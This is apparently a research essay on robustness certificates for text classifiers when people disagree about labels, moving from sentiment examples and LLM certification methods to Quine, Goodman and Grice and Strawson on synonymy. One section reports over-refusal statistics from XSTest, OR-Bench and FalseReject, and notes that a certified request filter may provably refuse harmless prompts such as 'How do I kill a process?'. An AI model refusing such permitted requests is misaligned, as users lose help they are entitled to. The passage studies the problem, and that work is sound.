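Suppose that 100 people label the review "The plot is thin but the acting is fine" as positive or negative, and 52 call it positive. Someone then replaces "fine" with "decent", and 49 call the new version positive. The majority label has changed from positive to negative, although the positive share fell by only three percentage points. Another swap might lower the positive share of a different review from 95% to 55% without changing its majority label.

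If the majority label is the true label, a certificate that covers both versions of the first review proves that the classifier mislabels the second version. A classifier that matched the majority on both versions would have to change its label when one near-synonym replaced another, and a guarantee over M(x) would probably count that change as a failure.

The three-point difference may be due to chance. If two random panels of 100 people each were asked about the same evenly divided review, their results would differ by three points or more about seven times in ten. Distinguishing a true shift of this size from chance would require more than 2,000 people for each version.

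### What could replace the majority label?

The simplest choice is to keep the majority label, since existing certificates require only that label. But when annotators split almost evenly, the certificate is as arbitrary as the label. If another panel had reversed the label, the same stable classifier would lose its certificate because its answer would count as wrong. For the disputed MNLI pairs, replacing one panel of 100 annotators with another could change certified accuracy by as much as 14 points.

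Another choice is to ask the model to predict how opinion is divided. Write π(x) for the share of people who call x positive and q(x) for the model's estimate of that share. For any x' in S(x),

|q(x') − π(x')| ≤ |q(x') − q(x)| + |q(x) − π(x)| + |π(x) − π(x')|.

The first term on the right is how far the model's estimate moves, which current methods can bound. If the estimate is q(x), the share of scrambled copies that a smoothed classifier labels positive, it moves by at most 0.19 in the earlier example with four replaceable words. The second term is the model's error on the original text, which can be measured from existing annotations. The third is how far people's opinion moves. With q(x) = 0.55, π(x) = 0.52 and a shift in opinion of at most 0.03, the model's estimate is within 0.25 of people's opinion for every variant, even if the majority label flips.

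Nobody can measure the third term for every variant of a long review. A language model might estimate it, but recent work summarised in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds only partial agreement between models' label distributions and people's. Closeness of opinion also isn't transitive. Fourteen swaps that each move opinion by three percentage points can take a review from 52% positive to 10%, so S(x) would have to limit the total change in opinion from x, not just the change from each swap.

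The bound also can't be very tight. Nie and colleagues measured the difference between their two panels by Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The distance averaged 0.061 on SNLI and 0.070 on MNLI. The swap from "fine" to "decent" gives less than 0.03, and a panel of 100 can't reliably check a bound that small.

The models they tested were much further from human opinion. The best had an average distance of 0.220 on SNLI, and on MNLI none did better than giving all three labels equal probability. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the majority label. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, instead trained models on the full distribution of human labels. Across three datasets, including ChaosNLI, this reduced the models' divergence from the annotators by 32% on average,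 with no loss of accuracy. No certificate for text seems to use such a model yet.

### Abstaining when people are divided

The oracle can also reject texts on which people disagree too much. Under the rule of Tramèr and colleagues, which requires more than 70% agreement for a new label, both versions of the "fine" review would have no label. The boundary is still sharp, since a text with 71% agreement has a label and one with 69% doesn't. But a text can go from positive to negative only if the share of people who call it positive falls by more than 40 points. If no permitted change moves opinion that far, a certificate for a labelled text can't require the classifier to give the opposite of the panel's label.

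The classifier would also have to be able to abstain. A certificate could require the correct label on x and either that label or an abstention on every other text in S(x). Certified accuracy would then cover only texts on which people largely agree, so it should be reported alongside the share of texts left out.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, tried abstention on images. They score the uncertainty of an image as

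1 − (share for the recorded label) + (largest share for any other label).

An image whose human labels split 52–48 has an ambiguity score of 0.96. When a robustly trained classifier skipped the 2% of test images with scores above 0.7, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. If it had misclassified every skipped image, accuracy would have risen to 60.7%, the maximum possible from skipping 2%. The researchers knew which images to skip because people had already labelled the test set many times, but a deployed classifier has no such labels.

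When a text has no single correct label, a robustness guarantee could use a model's own uncertainty, though this carries some risk. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, models were less certain about messages on which annotators disagreed more. But the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones and also differed more from people.

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) offers a less drastic option, also for images. Its classifier can return a small set of labels, with a proof that the set stays the same under every permitted change. Designers can also specify which labels may appear together, such as "highway" and "pasture" for a satellite photo that shows both. For the parachute example, the set could be "follows" and "undecided", and the proof would rule out "contradicts". With only two labels, as in sentiment analysis, a set containing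 both would not rule out either one.

### Whose label?

An even split can hide two groups that each largely agree. Suppose the panel for the "fine" review consists of 60 regular cinema-goers and 40 critics. At first, 50 cinema-goers and 2 critics call the review positive, for a total of 52. After the swap to "decent", 48 cinema-goers and 1 critic do, for a total of 49. The overall majority has flipped, but four fifths of the cinema-goers still say "positive" and nearly all the critics still say "negative".

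If O_g(x) is the label that group g gives to x, a certificate for that group proves that

f(x', g) = O_g(x) for all x' in S(x).

The classifier needs the group as an input because the same text now has two correct labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which one task was to predict how each named annotator would label a text, and another was to predict the overall distribution of labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, report that language models can predict individual annotators' labels effectively from examples, and that combining these predictions gives competitive estimates of the distribution.

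Naming the group whose judgement defines the correct label makes a certificate more precise, but that group can be evenly split too, which again leaves no single correct label. Somebody also has to choose the group, and a platform that certifies its moderation system against its own staff's judgement has proved nothing about the judgement of the people it moderates.

### Filters for harmful requests

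The choice of group matters especially for filters that screen requests to a language model. Such a filter has two clear labels, "allow" and "refuse", but people disagree about which requests should get which label.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) studies related systems that judge whether a model's response is safe. It requires these systems to give the same label to a response and all paraphrases that preserve its meaning, and uses a language model to decide which rewrites qualify. The target is therefore M(x), although the task has its own labels. A system that labels every response safe would meet the same-label requirement.

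Tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can detect the opposite failure. Paul Röttger and colleagues published the best-known one, XSTest, in 2024. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One such pair would be "How do I kill a process?", which is about computers, and "How do I kill a person?" In the first published results, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and GPT-4 about 6%.

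Later tests are much larger. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't. It also includes toxic prompts, and models that refused more of those tended to refuse more of the safe ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. FalseReject (2025), with 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, still found over-refusal among the 29 models it tested.

A filter with a robustness certificate may have to refuse harmless prompts like these. If it correctly refuses "How do I kill a person?" and is certified against any one-word replacement, it provably also refuses "How do I kill a process?" Designers who accept such false alarms, as Casadio and colleagues do, can count them with over-refusal tests. A two-sided guarantee would instead put the harmless question in C(x) and require the filter to allow it.

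The example also shows that the number of words changed is a poor guide to how much opinion changes. Nearly everyone would allow the question about the process and refuse the one about the person, so changing one word shifts opinion by almost 100 percentage points. A paraphrase of a borderline request might replace every word and shift opinion by only three points, yet still reverse the majority label. Contrast prompts work best for pairs like the process and person questions. For borderline requests, someone must first decide whose label the test should use, and OR-Bench leaves that judgement to a panel of language models.

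### Certifying a language model through closed answers

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels. CluCERT avoids this problem by restricting what the model may write. Wang and colleagues instruct ChatGPT-3.5 to answer "positive" or "negative" for film reviews, to name one of four topics for news, and to return only the final number for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The certificate then applies to a label or a number, as it would for any other classifier.

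The method first uses a language model to rank the words of the text by importance, and drops the less important ones. It then makes 1,000 copies by hiding some of the remaining words and filling the gaps with similar words, mostly from WordNet. It groups the copies by their embeddings and keeps only the largest group, assuming that copies whose meaning has changed will fall into other groups. ChatGPT labels the remaining copies, and the majority label is the answer. If the vote counts for the top two labels are too close to separate statistically, the method abstains. Because this depends on ChatGPT's votes, the method may abstain when people agree on the label, or answer when they disagree.

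The certificate covers the largest number of replaced words for which

lead > 2γΔ,

where Δ is the chance that a copy leaves at least one replaced word visible, as in RanMASK, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 for how often the label changes when this happens. Wang and colleagues report the average number of replaced words covered, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills the gaps:

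| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

There is reason to read these figures as estimates, not guarantees. The proof assumes that when all the replaced words are hidden, a copy of the altered text is identical to a copy of the original. That is true if the gaps stay blank, as in RanMASK, but CluCERT fills them with synonyms of the hidden words. A copy of "The acting is superb" might end in "excellent", while the matching copy of "The acting is dreadful" ends in "awful". The formal definition gives the program only the text with its gaps, but finding a synonym for a hidden word requires knowing that word.

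The proof also leaves out the grouping step. A replaced word could change which group is largest, and so which copies get a vote. Wang and colleagues set γ to the share of copies with the predicted label instead of calculating it, which is nearly the same approximation that Zeng and colleagues made for RanMASK. The certificate also counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text and might change which words survive the first step.

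For maths problems, even a valid proof would be worrying, because the formal guarantee allows any replacement, including "four apples" for "three apples", which usually changes the correct answer. An average of 1.16 means at least some problems have a certificate for two words. If those certificates were valid, many would prove that the model keeps its original answer when the correct answer has changed.

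### When do two free answers count as the same?

A summary or a piece of advice can't be chosen from a fixed set of answers. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain why certificates for classifiers don't carry over to generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 100-token reply has 50,000^100 possible versions, and changing one token affects every token after it. Their certificates cover changes to a model's training data, not its input, but they too had to decide which changes in the output matter.

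They call a reply stable if no token can change, and valid if it can't become one of a set of harmful replies specified in advance. Stability suits laboratory instructions, where 2.3 grams must not become 2.2. It is too strict for cleaning advice, where the reply can start with either "You" or "To" as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia instead of water.

The guarantees for the two properties can be very different. The method trains many models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on the next token, so one changed training example can affect at most one vote. Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for "Add", 38 for "Pipette" and 2 for "Mix". "Add" still wins after any 10 changes, but 11 could produce a tie with "Pipette". An attacker would need 32 changes to make "Mix" win outright. If "Mix" is the only harmful word, the reply is stable against 10 changes and valid against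 31.

The harmful set contains particular sequences of tokens, so a proof that the model can't write one dangerous sentence doesn't cover the same advice in other words. To cover paraphrases, someone would have to specify which sentences mean the same thing.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, group answers by meaning to detect when a model is making things up. They ask the model the same question several times and put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other in the context of the question. They then compute the entropy of the groups, which is low if most answers fall into one group and high if they are spread over many.

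Suppose that a model answers the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* ten times. It answers "Charles Darwin" six times, "It was Darwin" twice and "Alfred Russel Wallace" twice. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.95. Once the two Darwin answers are in one group, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50.

A certificate for free text could use the same test and require f(x') and f(x) to entail each other for every x' in S(x). Every permitted answer would then have to lie in M(f(x)), the set of texts that mean the same as the original answer. So even if the task alone determines S(x), the certificate would still require the outputs to have the same meaning.

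Annotator disagreement is a problem here too, because the two-way test relies on the same judgment that ChaosNLI's annotators made, whether one sentence follows from another. If one answer said that a person was gliding with a huge parachute and another that the person was falling to safety, 50 of 100 people would deny that the second follows from the first, so a single vote could decide whether the answers belong together. The test is also very strict about detail, and would separate the correct answers about Darwin that differ only in whether they give the year.

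A proof would require fixing the grouping in advance, since groups built from a sample of answers could differ between x and x'. The easiest way is to compare every answer with one reference answer and label it "equivalent" or "not equivalent". The system is then a classifier again, so the usual proofs apply, but calling an answer "equivalent" means only that the comparison model gave it that label.

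A language model used to judge text is least reliable where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn of a set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A language model that made the same judgements in yes-or-no form scored 0.93 on the items with full agreement, but 0.755 on those where no answer had a majority.

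In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) relax a different part of the guarantee by certifying language models against random changes to the prompt instead of the worst permitted change. This may be enough when users happen to phrase the same request differently, but not when an attacker searches for a wording that fails. This approach also leaves open which prompts count as the same request.

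## Does tying sameness to a task solve the synonymy problem or hide it?

A guarantee over "the same meaning" needs an account of when two texts mean the same. Philosophers looked for one in the mid-twentieth century, and some concluded that sameness of meaning was too unclear a notion to use. If they were right, nobody can aim at M(x). L(x) seems to avoid this problem because it requires only that a person would give two texts the same label, though the label may still depend on sameness of meaning in some less obvious way.

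These philosophers wrote decades before anyone certified a text classifier, and no robustness paper seems to use their arguments. Applying those arguments to perturbation sets is therefore a new step, and the philosophers are not responsible for it.

### Quine's circle

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, started from analyticity, a notion related to synonymy. A statement is analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, whatever the facts are. Replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" turns "No bachelor is married" into "No unmarried man is married", which is true by logic alone. So an explanation of synonymy would also explain analyticity.

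Dictionaries can't explain what synonymy is. A lexicographer who writes that "bachelor" means "unmarried man" is only reporting that people already use the two expressions as synonyms.

Quine then tried interchangeability, the test that two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never turns a truth into a falsehood. Some failures of this test are superficial. Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" doesn't work in "bachelor of arts", and it makes "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" false. Quine set these cases aside by treating fixed phrases and quotations as single words.

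The more serious problem is that the result depends on the language. Suppose every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. In a language limited to stating which things have which properties, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are then interchangeable, although they differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" separates them, since a creature with a heart necessarily has a heart but doesn't necessarily have a kidney. But "necessarily", in the sense this test needs, applies only to analytic statements. Quine compared the argument to "a closed curve in space" because anyone who uses the word this way must already understand analyticity, which synonymy was supposed to explain.

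Quine was looking only for what he called cognitive synonymy, and he assumed that no two expressions share all their associations and their poetic quality. So even a successful account of cognitive synonymy would have been no use for tasks about form.

### Could any two texts mean the same?

Nelson Goodman had gone further in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, he began with a term's extension, the things it applies to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" differ in meaning but have the same extension, because both apply to nothing. Goodman therefore also compared compounds containing the terms. "Unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture" have different extensions, because a picture of a unicorn isn't a picture of a centaur. On his criterion, two terms have the same meaning only if they have the same extension and so do all their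 corresponding compounds.

No two different terms meet this criterion. Goodman counts the phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" as a bachelor-description but not as an unmarried-man-description, even though it describes nobody. The terms "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" therefore have different extensions, and the same construction works for any other pair of terms. Goodman accepted this result and replaced sameness of meaning with degrees of likeness. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" are very alike because only such contrived phrases separate them, while ordinary pictures separate "unicorn" from "centaur".

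*A reconception of meaning* disputes the proof, arguing that Goodman's trick amounts to using quotation as a test, which he had rejected. If that is right, the contrived phrase distinguishes the two terms by their wording, much as counting letters would.

Benson Mates reached a similar conclusion from reports of belief in his 1950 paper *Synonymity*. His argument works with "film" and "movie":

1. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the film is good believes that the film is good.
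2. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the film is good believes that the movie is good.

The first statement is presumably true, but one person with an odd theory about the word "movie" is enough to make the second false. The statements differ by a single swap, so if synonyms must be interchangeable everywhere, "film" and "movie" aren't synonyms. The same holds for any pair of words whose equivalence someone could doubt. Belief reports could be left out of the test, as quotations were, because they are partly about wording, but then someone has to decide which other contexts to leave out.

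If we extend these strict standards from words to whole texts, M(x) contains only x. A certificate over M(x) would then prove only that the classifier labels x correctly, which anyone could check by running the classifier once.

### Grice and Strawson's defence

Grice and Strawson's *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) argues that Quine showed much less than he claimed. Philosophers mostly agree on which statements to call analytic, even when they have never discussed those statements before. If people apply a pair of contrasting terms in the same way to an open-ended range of cases, the terms mark a real distinction, even if nobody can define it. Nobody has defined "morally wrong" without related words such as "blameworthy" either, yet few people conclude that the term is senseless.

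They also argued that anyone who says sentence synonymy makes no sense must say the same of sentence meaning. If a sentence has a meaning, we can ask what it means. We can then call two sentences synonymous if every true answer to that question about one is also a true answer about the other.

They offered an informal explanation instead of a definition. If a man says his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, we don't believe him, but the child could prove us wrong. If he says the three-year-old is an adult, and insists he means it literally, we don't understand what he is claiming.

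Annotators could apply this contrast by including a rewording in M(x) only if it would be baffling to assert either text while denying the other. "The film is good but the movie isn't", said of one film, is baffling. "The acting is superb but it isn't excellent" is odd, but a listener might work out what the speaker meant. Some rewordings would be borderline, but Grice and Strawson never required a sharp boundary.

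Goodman had already denied the agreement they relied on. In a 1947 letter to Quine and Morton White, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that he couldn't say whether a given sentence was analytic because he didn't have "even implicit criteria". Whether people share a working notion of synonymy is partly an empirical question, and many of the crowd workers in Hauser and colleagues' study at first accepted "good" for "bad".

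### What the label avoids

A reader can tell that "The acting is superb" and "The music is wonderful" are both positive reviews without settling any of this. The condition for sharing a label, O(x') = O(x), doesn't involve meaning, necessity or definition.

The label also meets the standard that Goodman set in his letter. He couldn't define "projectible", which describes a predicate that we can extend from known cases to new ones, but he could usually tell whether a given predicate was projectible. He therefore said that he understood the term in extension. People who sort reviews understand "positive" in at least this way.

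Quine proposed a behavioural substitute for synonymy of his own in his 1960 book *Word and Object*. As the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine, Willard Van Orman* explains it, the stimulus meaning of a sentence for a speaker depends on which kinds of stimulation would prompt the speaker to assent to it. Two sentences are stimulus-synonymous for that speaker if they have the same stimulus meaning. If A(s, e) records whether the speaker would assent to sentence s under stimulation e, the condition is

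A(s, e) = A(s', e) for every e.

For "The acting is superb", the stimulations could be performances. The speaker watches each one and either assents to the sentence or doesn't. A stimulus-synonymous sentence has to get the same response after every performance.

Sharing a label is a different and much weaker relation than synonymy. A sentiment task keeps one question fixed, "Is this review positive?", and the reader answers it for two reviews. Two reviews that share a label are like two performances that both prompt assent to "The acting is superb", and nobody would call those performances synonymous. The reviews correspond to the performances, not to sentences about them.

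Quine counts two sentences as stimulus-synonymous for a whole community only if they are stimulus-synonymous for nearly every individual speaker, whereas two texts can share a majority label even if most individuals label them differently. Suppose 100 annotators label two reviews. Annotators 1 to 60 call the first positive, and annotators 41 to 100 call the second positive. Both reviews get the label "positive" by 60 votes to 40, but 80 annotators gave them different labels.

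Goodman's replacement for synonymy comes closer to task-based sameness in one respect. *A reconception of meaning* describes it as likeness of meaning "with respect to pertinent contexts", and a task could determine which contexts are pertinent. For someone who only wants to know whether to see a film, "superb" and "excellent" are alike enough. But likeness comes in degrees, unlike sharing a label. "Superb" and "decent" may both make a review positive without being much alike.

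Arne Næss, in *Interpretation and Preciseness* (1953), made synonymity relative to persons and situations, so a sentence as one person uses it on one occasion can be synonymous with another sentence as someone else uses it on another occasion. A label must also be specified for a person and a situation, since "The film is sick" is praise from some reviewers and a complaint from others. But Næss was still comparing what the sentences mean, whereas a sentiment task compares only one judgement about them.

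So none of the three had proposed the label as an answer to the synonymy problem. The label offers a relation that people can apply without first agreeing on a theory of meaning. There are four arguments that relying on the label only hides the problem.

### Do two guidelines set the same task?

Annotators need instructions in words. Suppose one team tells its annotators to mark a review positive if the writer liked the film, and another team tells its annotators to mark it positive if the writer recommends the film. To decide whether the teams have set the same task, it seems we have to ask whether their instructions mean the same thing, which is a question about synonymy.

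We can compare the labels instead. "I loved it, but I can't recommend it to anyone" is positive under the first guideline but not the second, so the tasks differ. If the two guidelines gave every text the same label, every L(x) and every certificate would also be the same, because a certificate depends on a guideline only through the labels. The guidelines would then have the same extension, which Quine thought was as close to synonymy as we need to get for most purposes.

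However, the guidelines must produce matching labels for the altered texts in every S(x), as well as for the reviews in a dataset. Among ordinary reviews, liking a film and recommending it may go together almost as reliably as having a heart and having kidneys, but an attacker can write an exception. Agreement on a random sample therefore can't establish agreement on the altered texts.

One could also object that annotators must understand "recommends" before they can sort anything. Quine says something similar about explication, Carnap's name for replacing a vague expression with a sharper one. An explication may change how we use the expression in unclear cases, but in clear cases the old and new sentences, taken as wholes, must be synonymous. Explication therefore depends on existing synonymy.

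A guideline that replaces "positive" with "recommends the film" resembles an explication but has to preserve less. The clear reviews must keep their labels, but sentences about them need not keep their meaning. Annotators have to understand the guideline, but they can follow it without comparing it with another instruction. Grice and Strawson would say that if the instruction has a meaning, it makes sense to ask which other instructions share it. That may well be true, but the certificate doesn't depend on which ones do.

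### Labels for texts that nobody has read

A typical film review has about 10^31 variants under the lists of Jia and colleagues. The claim that they all lie in L(x) is about how people would label them if they read them. In 1951, Quine excluded statements about what would have happened from his strict language for science, counting them and "necessarily" among its "debatable devices". By that standard, the label is suspect too. But by 1960 he relied on such statements himself, because the definition of stimulus meaning refers to what would prompt assent.

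Predicting these labels requires knowing what the words mean, but not which words are synonyms. We expect readers to call "The story is slight but the performance is splendid" positive because we know that "splendid" expresses praise. Someone who thinks "splendid" and "superb" differ slightly in meaning will make the same prediction.

Another worry comes from Goodman's "grue" paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up as the need to tell projectible predicates from others. We can call a text quasi-positive if a panel has read it and found it positive, or if no panel has read it and a panel would find it negative. Every review that a panel has found positive so far is also quasi-positive. If we project "positive" onto the unread variants, we expect readers to find them positive, but if we project "quasi-positive", we expect readers to find them negative. Everyone projects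 "positive", but the labels collected so far fit both predicates equally well.

The same puzzle affects every prediction from known cases to unknown ones, including the prediction that a bridge will hold tomorrow. It shows that a guarantee about labels depends on induction, which is a different problem from synonymy and one that engineers routinely accept.

Grice and Strawson's argument for analyticity from open-ended agreement applies well here. If two panels separately label variants that neither has seen and their labels match, they share a way of applying the label to new cases, even if their guideline doesn't spell it out. Their labels often differ on disputed texts, and then there may be no fact about how "people" would label the text until someone specifies which people.

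The correct label can also depend on when a sentence is read. Jia and colleagues report a swap that turned "bad" Christmas films into "wicked" ones. If more readers came to hear "wicked" as praise, the label of such a sentence would change although the guideline and the network had stayed the same. Deciding whether the old label was wrong or the word had changed requires Grice and Strawson's distinction between giving up a statement as false and giving it up because its words have taken on a new sense. That distinction requires some notion of sameness of meaning over time. A designer can avoid it by attaching a panel and a year to the oracle, but the guarantee may then go out of date.

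### Word lists written for another purpose

Designers who promise to preserve the label still fill S(x) from lists of synonyms. Even Jia and colleagues' adjusted word vectors depend on synonyms that someone has already recorded. Whoever recorded them did the work of Quine's lexicographer, who reports synonymy without explaining it. Judgements about meaning therefore determine what a promise about labels covers.

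The reply is that the source of a swap doesn't matter if someone then tests it. A designer can take candidates from a thesaurus, from a language model or at random, and ask readers to label the resulting texts. If the label stays the same for every combination of the swaps, using a thesaurus only saved the designer some time.

But hardly anyone has done this testing. Without it, the argument for a perturbation set has to be that every swap keeps the meaning and the label depends only on meaning, so every swap keeps the label. On Goodman's view, the first premise is false for every swap, because different words can be similar in meaning but never identical. We could weaken the premise to say that the words are similar enough, but the only useful standard for "enough" is that the swap keeps the label, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

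The objection is therefore largely right about the published guarantees. Their claim is about labels, but the evidence for it is mostly about meaning. This is a fault in how people build S(x), and they could correct it without changing the target.

### Adding more tasks

The last argument concerns what happens when a guarantee has to serve several tasks. Let O_t be the oracle for task t. For a collection T of tasks, the texts that keep the label on all of them are

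L_T(x) = all texts x' with O_t(x') = O_t(x) for every t in T.

This is the intersection of the label-preserving sets for the separate tasks. Adding a task can remove texts from it but can never put any back. For example, let x be "The film is superb" and start with four altered versions:

| Task added | Version that drops out |
|---|---|
| Is the verdict positive or negative? | "The film is dreadful" |
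| Is the verdict about the whole film or one part of it? | "The music is superb" |
| Does the text contain the word "movie"? | "The movie is superb" |
| How many letters does the last word have? | "The film is excellent" |

After four tasks, only x is left. A collection of k yes-or-no tasks can sort texts into at most 2^k groups, so telling apart the 36 versions of the review with the thin plot takes at least six tasks. For 10^31 variants, the minimum is 103, which would be enough if the variants were numbered in binary and each task were to identify one digit. Real tasks overlap and would separate texts more slowly, but 103 is still very small compared with 10^31.

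How far the set of texts that count as the same as x shrinks depends on which tasks T contains. If T includes enough tasks about form, only x remains. For example, ten questions are enough to single out "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", one about the number of words and nine about which word is in each position.

Suppose that T contains exactly the tasks whose labels depend only on meaning. Every text in M(x) then has the same label as x on each of these tasks. One of the tasks is "Does this text mean the same as x?", and every text outside M(x) gets a different label from x on it. Hence L_T(x) = M(x).

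The derivation uses the notion of meaning twice, first to decide which tasks belong in T and then in the task that removes the remaining texts. It therefore has the same problem as interchangeability, which Quine called meaningless until someone specifies the language. A language without "necessarily" couldn't distinguish "creature with a heart" from "creature with kidneys", and a language with it already relied on the notion that interchangeability was meant to explain. Similarly, a collection of ordinary tasks may be too coarse to reach M(x), and if it is fine enough, only someone who already understands sameness of meaning can tell that it isn't too fine.

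Stimulus synonymy can be seen as an attempt to reach the end point without this help. Each stimulation can be treated as a task in which a speaker either assents to a text or doesn't. The texts that get the same response as x on every task are exactly those stimulus-synonymous with it, and the definition never mentions meaning. But this set isn't M(x). Nearly everyone would assent to "Two plus two is four" and to "Dogs exist" whatever they were looking at, so the two sentences are stimulus-synonymous. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes Quine's notion of synonymy from the intuitive one.

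It is also hard to say which tasks are about form, though counting letters clearly is. Suppes (1984), in *A Puzzle about Responses and Congruence of Meaning*, considers a man who responds affirmatively in less than 200 milliseconds to the assertion that Cicero was bald, but takes longer when the assertion is about Tully, which is another name for the same Roman. A task of predicting his response time would separate the two names, and we could argue about whether the difference reflects meaning, spelling or familiarity. Mates's statements raise the same problem for inference. If a classifier must say whether the second statement follows from the first, it is unclear whether the right answer depends on what "movie" means or on what people think about the word.

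The best reply to the argument is that no classifier performs every task. For six named tasks, L_T(x) has an exact definition that doesn't involve meaning, and it needn't resemble M(x). If the tasks are sentiment and topic, "The acting is superb" and "The music is superb" are in the same set, since both are positive and both are about a film. Adding tasks makes the set smaller, but that alone doesn't make it a set of synonyms. The set has to shrink to its limit only if it must serve every future task.

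### One closed task or language in general

For one closed task, the label does solve the problem. Suppose a named panel reads all 36 versions of the review about the thin plot and labels every one positive. Those 36 judgements then establish that S(x) lies inside L(x), and none of the four arguments applies. The labels already exist, so nobody has to interpret the guideline further or predict a label. It no longer matters that the swaps came from a list of synonyms, and there is no second task to intersect with the first.

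Most published certificates concern a single task but cover far more texts than a panel could read. For these, the arguments from guidelines and unread texts both depend on how people would label new cases. That is a hard empirical question, and a wrong answer can make a certificate guarantee an error, but it isn't the question Quine and Goodman asked. The argument from word lists holds until someone tests how combinations of swaps affect labels. The argument from added tasks doesn't apply, because there is only one task.

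A supplier that promises stability under rewording for whatever its customers do next has no panel, guideline or finite collection of tasks. If it includes tasks about form, the promise covers almost no rewordings. If it leaves them out, it must say which tasks depend on meaning alone, so the argument from added tasks succeeds and the supplier needs M(x) after all. The same is true of a certificate that requires free-text answers to mean the same.

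How bad that is depends on whether Quine or Grice and Strawson were right in their 1950s debate about synonymy. If Quine was right, "the same meaning" adds nothing clear to the list of rewordings that the supplier has tested. If Grice and Strawson were right, the supplier can ask speakers about new rewordings and expect a fair amount of agreement, with some cases that nobody can decide. Their position seems more plausible for everyday rewordings such as "film" and "movie", but it gives little help with the borderline rewordings that an attacker would look for.

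The supplier could also follow Carnap and decide by convention which expressions count as synonyms. That would make the promise exact, but Quine complained that only the heading "Semantical Rules" distinguishes such rules from other statements, and a list headed "Synonyms" would have the same problem. Grice and Strawson held that we understand synonymy by convention only because we already know synonymy from usage. A customer who complains that "movie" is missing from the entry for "film" is appealing to usage, and the supplier can't answer by pointing to the list.
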